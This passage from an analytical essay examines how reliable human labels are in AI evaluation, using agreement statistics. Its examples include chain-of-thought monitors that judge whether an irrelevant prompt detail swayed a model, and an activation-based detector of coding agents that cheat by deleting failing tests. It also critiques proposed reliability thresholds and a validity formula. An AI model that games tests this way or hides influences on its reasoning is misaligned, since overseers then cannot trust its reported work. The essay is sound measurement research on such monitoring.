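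Some of the disagreement may come from haste. Each annotator spent two hours on the task, which is about 90 seconds per four-turn run if the pairs divided the transcripts equally. Slower reading might raise agreement without any change to the rubric.

### What one annotator can show

Many papers compare a detector with a single person, which leaves no agreement between people to calculate. The square-root limit still provides a lower bound on the labels' reliability. If a detector correlates with the labels at $v$, then $v$ can't exceed $\sqrt{R}$, so

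$$R \ge v^2$$

Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They added an irrelevant detail to a prompt, such as an airline's poor labour record, and asked whether the reasoning revealed that the detail had influenced the model's answer. One person then labelled 120 cases without seeing the monitor's verdicts. The person and the monitor agreed on 106 cases, 30 "yes" and 76 "no". Of the other 14, 10 were "yes" only from the monitor and 4 only from the person. These counts give a kappa of 0.73.

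Kappa never exceeds the correlation when agreement is positive, so squaring kappa gives a lower bound on the reliability of $0.73^2$, or 0.53. With only 120 cases, though, kappa has a rough 95% interval from 0.59 to 0.86, and the lower end gives a bound of only 0.35.

The same reasoning puts the monitor's correlation with the consensus score between 0.73 and 1. It is 0.73 if the labels are perfectly reliable, in which case every mismatch is the monitor's error, and 1 if their reliability is 0.53, in which case the monitor could be flawless. Labels from one annotator can't narrow the range further.

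The bound also applies only to this annotator and this mix of cases. Another person might be less consistent. Duzan and Stickland chose two cases that the monitor had missed for every one it had detected. In their coding tasks, where the detail was a casual aside, the monitor detected 93% of the cases in which the model changed its answer. If each kind of verdict were right as often there as in the sample, kappa would fall to about 0.28, and the lower bound on reliability to 0.08. A bound that low would be almost useless, but it wouldn't mean the labels were bad.

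In most of the 14 disagreements, the model discussed the detail and then dismissed it. The monitor tended to count this as influence and the person didn't. The monitor's instructions mostly tell it to answer "no" when the model dismisses the detail, so these may be the monitor's errors. But a detail can also affect a model that claims to have ignored it. A second annotator would show whether people disagree on the same cases.

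### A much higher kappa

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses a coding agent's internal activations to spot cheating, such as deleting a failing test instead of fixing the code. In an audit of 305 transcripts, one annotator who was not an author labelled the transcripts without seeing the existing labels and matched them on 97.0%, with a reported kappa of 0.94.

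Squaring 0.94 gives a reliability of at least 0.88, much higher than the 0.53 for the reasoning monitor. The difference is probably partly because an altered test file is easier to recognise than an influence on a model's reasoning. Even so, the annotator matched the exact category of cheating on only 78.5% of transcripts.

The kappa of 0.88 is weaker evidence of label quality than it appears, because the annotator used a language model to help read the code and GPT-5.4 had produced most of the existing labels. The annotator made every final decision, but if the two models misread the same code in the same way, kappa would rise without the labels being any better.

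The two audits also check different things. Duzan and Stickland compared a person's judgments with the monitor's, while Jiang and colleagues compared a person's judgments with the labels they used to train and test their detector. The detector's AUROC of 0.997, averaged over programming problems, therefore measures how well the detector reproduces those labels, including GPT-5.4's mistakes. Jiang and colleagues' audit is some evidence that the labels are mostly right, but it doesn't test the detector directly.

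It also doesn't measure the labels' error rate across the whole dataset, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. They sampled transcripts from each label category, so the sample's mix of common and rare categories differs from the full dataset's. The annotator confirmed all 30 sampled transcripts that a simple rule had marked as honest, but with so few transcripts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 12%. GPT-5.4 checked 901 transcripts of this kind and found cheating in five, or 0.6%. This estimate is tighter because the sample is larger, but it depends on GPT-5.4's judgments being correct.

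Neither audit shows how often two people would disagree, or whether people and AI models make the same mistakes.

### Agreement figures in 55 papers

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and related rating methods, published or posted between 2022 and 2026. Twenty-six reported no recognised statistic for agreement between raters. Caban describes these as the papers with no chance-corrected statistic, but five others gave only raw percentages, which aren't corrected for chance, so the count under that description should be 31.

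These figures don't show how common the problem is in the field, because Caban picked the papers to cover nine topics, favoured prominent work, and defined three of the topics partly by the kind of reporting expected there. Five of the papers, including a survey and a guide to choosing agreement statistics, had no ratings of their own to report. Others, such as SWE-bench, score an agent's code by running tests. Kappa is meaningless when a fixed program gives the only verdict, although the program can still be wrong.

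Caban also concludes that 80% of the papers reported agreement badly or not at all. Three language models coded the same papers to check this. Krippendorff's alpha across Caban and the models was 0.83 for which statistic a paper used, but only 0.54 for whether that statistic was suitable. Their estimates of the share of papers with poor or missing reporting ranged from 61% to 84%. As Caban says, the count of missing statistics is therefore much more dependable than the 80% figure.

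### Fixed thresholds for reliability

Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 for decisions about deployment or regulation. The 0.67 minimum comes from Krippendorff's guidance, and the other two are Caban's own.

If a benchmark uses one label per transcript, these thresholds limit a detector's correlation to 0.82, 0.84 and 0.89. Moving from the threshold for exploratory work to the one for safety scoring therefore barely changes what a benchmark can measure. Sampling error will often be larger than the gap between thresholds. For example, the kappa of 0.78 for the phone agents described earlier had an interval from 0.69 to 0.87, which includes two of the three thresholds.

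It is also unspecified whether the thresholds apply to a single rater's label or to an average. If single labels have a reliability of 0.40, the average of six raters' labels has a reliability of 0.80. A benchmark that uses these averages would meet the strictest standard, although its single-label reliability would fail even the exploratory one.

A fixed threshold can also reject labels that are good enough for their purpose. In the audit by Jia and colleagues, kappa is at most 0.60, so the labels fail all three standards. Under the simplest assumptions, they are still good enough to show that the judge, at 78%, scores well below the 89% a flawless judge would get. A threshold can also accept bad labels, because raters who all overlook the same kind of sabotage could easily agree often enough to pass.

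A minimum alpha makes more sense when a team acts on individual labels, for example by suspending an agent after one reviewer calls a run unsafe. Even then, the team should base the minimum on how much harm a wrong decision would do and how many reviewers there are. When a published benchmark has a low alpha, readers have good reason to look for a vague rubric or careless labelling, but not to discard the results automatically.

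### Multiplying validities

Caban also proposes a limit on the validity of a whole evaluation:

$$V_{\text{total}} \le V_1 \times V_2 \times V_3$$

Here $V_1$ measures how closely the tasks match those the benchmark should contain, $V_2$ how well simulated users stand in for real ones, and $V_3$ how well raters or judges agree. If the three values are 0.70, 0.75 and 0.75, the limit is their product, 0.39. If the product is 0.50 or less, Caban advises against using the evaluation for consequential decisions without independent validation. If it is 0.30 or less, Caban recommends redesigning the evaluation.

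Caban calls the formula a conceptual model and doesn't claim to prove it. It is false as a strict limit. Suppose the tasks and simulated users are perfect, so $V_1$ and $V_2$ are both 1, and human labels have a reliability of 0.64. An AI judge whose verdicts are all correct can have a kappa of at most 0.80 with one person's labels. If $V_3$ is that kappa, the formula wrongly caps the judge's validity at 0.80. If $V_3$ is the agreement between two people, the cap is 0.64, even though each person's labels can correlate with the facts at 0.80.

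A similar formula would work if each term were a correlation and each stage added its own unrelated error, because correlations multiply along such a chain. With one human label per transcript, the last term would be $\sqrt{R}$. But Caban's $V_1$ is the overlap between two sets of tasks, which isn't a correlation. $V_1$ could be 0.5 because half the tasks are of the wrong kind, and the benchmark might still rank agents correctly if the same agents do well on both kinds.

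The recommended cutoffs can therefore mislead. If a benchmark's tasks and simulation were perfect, a kappa of 0.50 between raters would put it at the level where Caban advises against using it alone. A detector could still reach a correlation of 0.71 with one rater's labels and 0.91 with the average of five raters' labels.

Checking all three stages is still worthwhile. Caban cites a finding that agents doing nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in $\tau$-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Better labels can't fix a flaw like that. Reporting each problem separately is more useful than combining them into one figure by multiplication, because the builder can then see what to repair.

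### Figures to publish

Caban recommends that every evaluation report its agreement statistic, the threshold and the reason for choosing the statistic. The underlying counts would be more useful, because readers can calculate other statistics from them. Duzan and Stickland publish all four counts for their 120 cases, which is why it is possible to work out how kappa would change with a different mix. A benchmark's builder should publish:

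1. The number of transcripts and raters, how the builder chose them, and what the raters could see.
2. Tables of counts comparing raters with each other and with the detector, or preferably every original label with an anonymous rater identifier.
3. The reliability of one label and of the final labels, with intervals and the name of the coefficient.
4. The detector's raw score, the highest score it could reach on the same measure, and a typical rater's score against the same labels.
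5. The corrected score with its interval and assumptions, if the labels are reliable enough to support a correction.
6. The number of transcripts that the builder removed or relabelled after a dispute.
7. The detector's and raters' hits, misses and false alarms on transcripts whose true status is known, separately for each kind of case.
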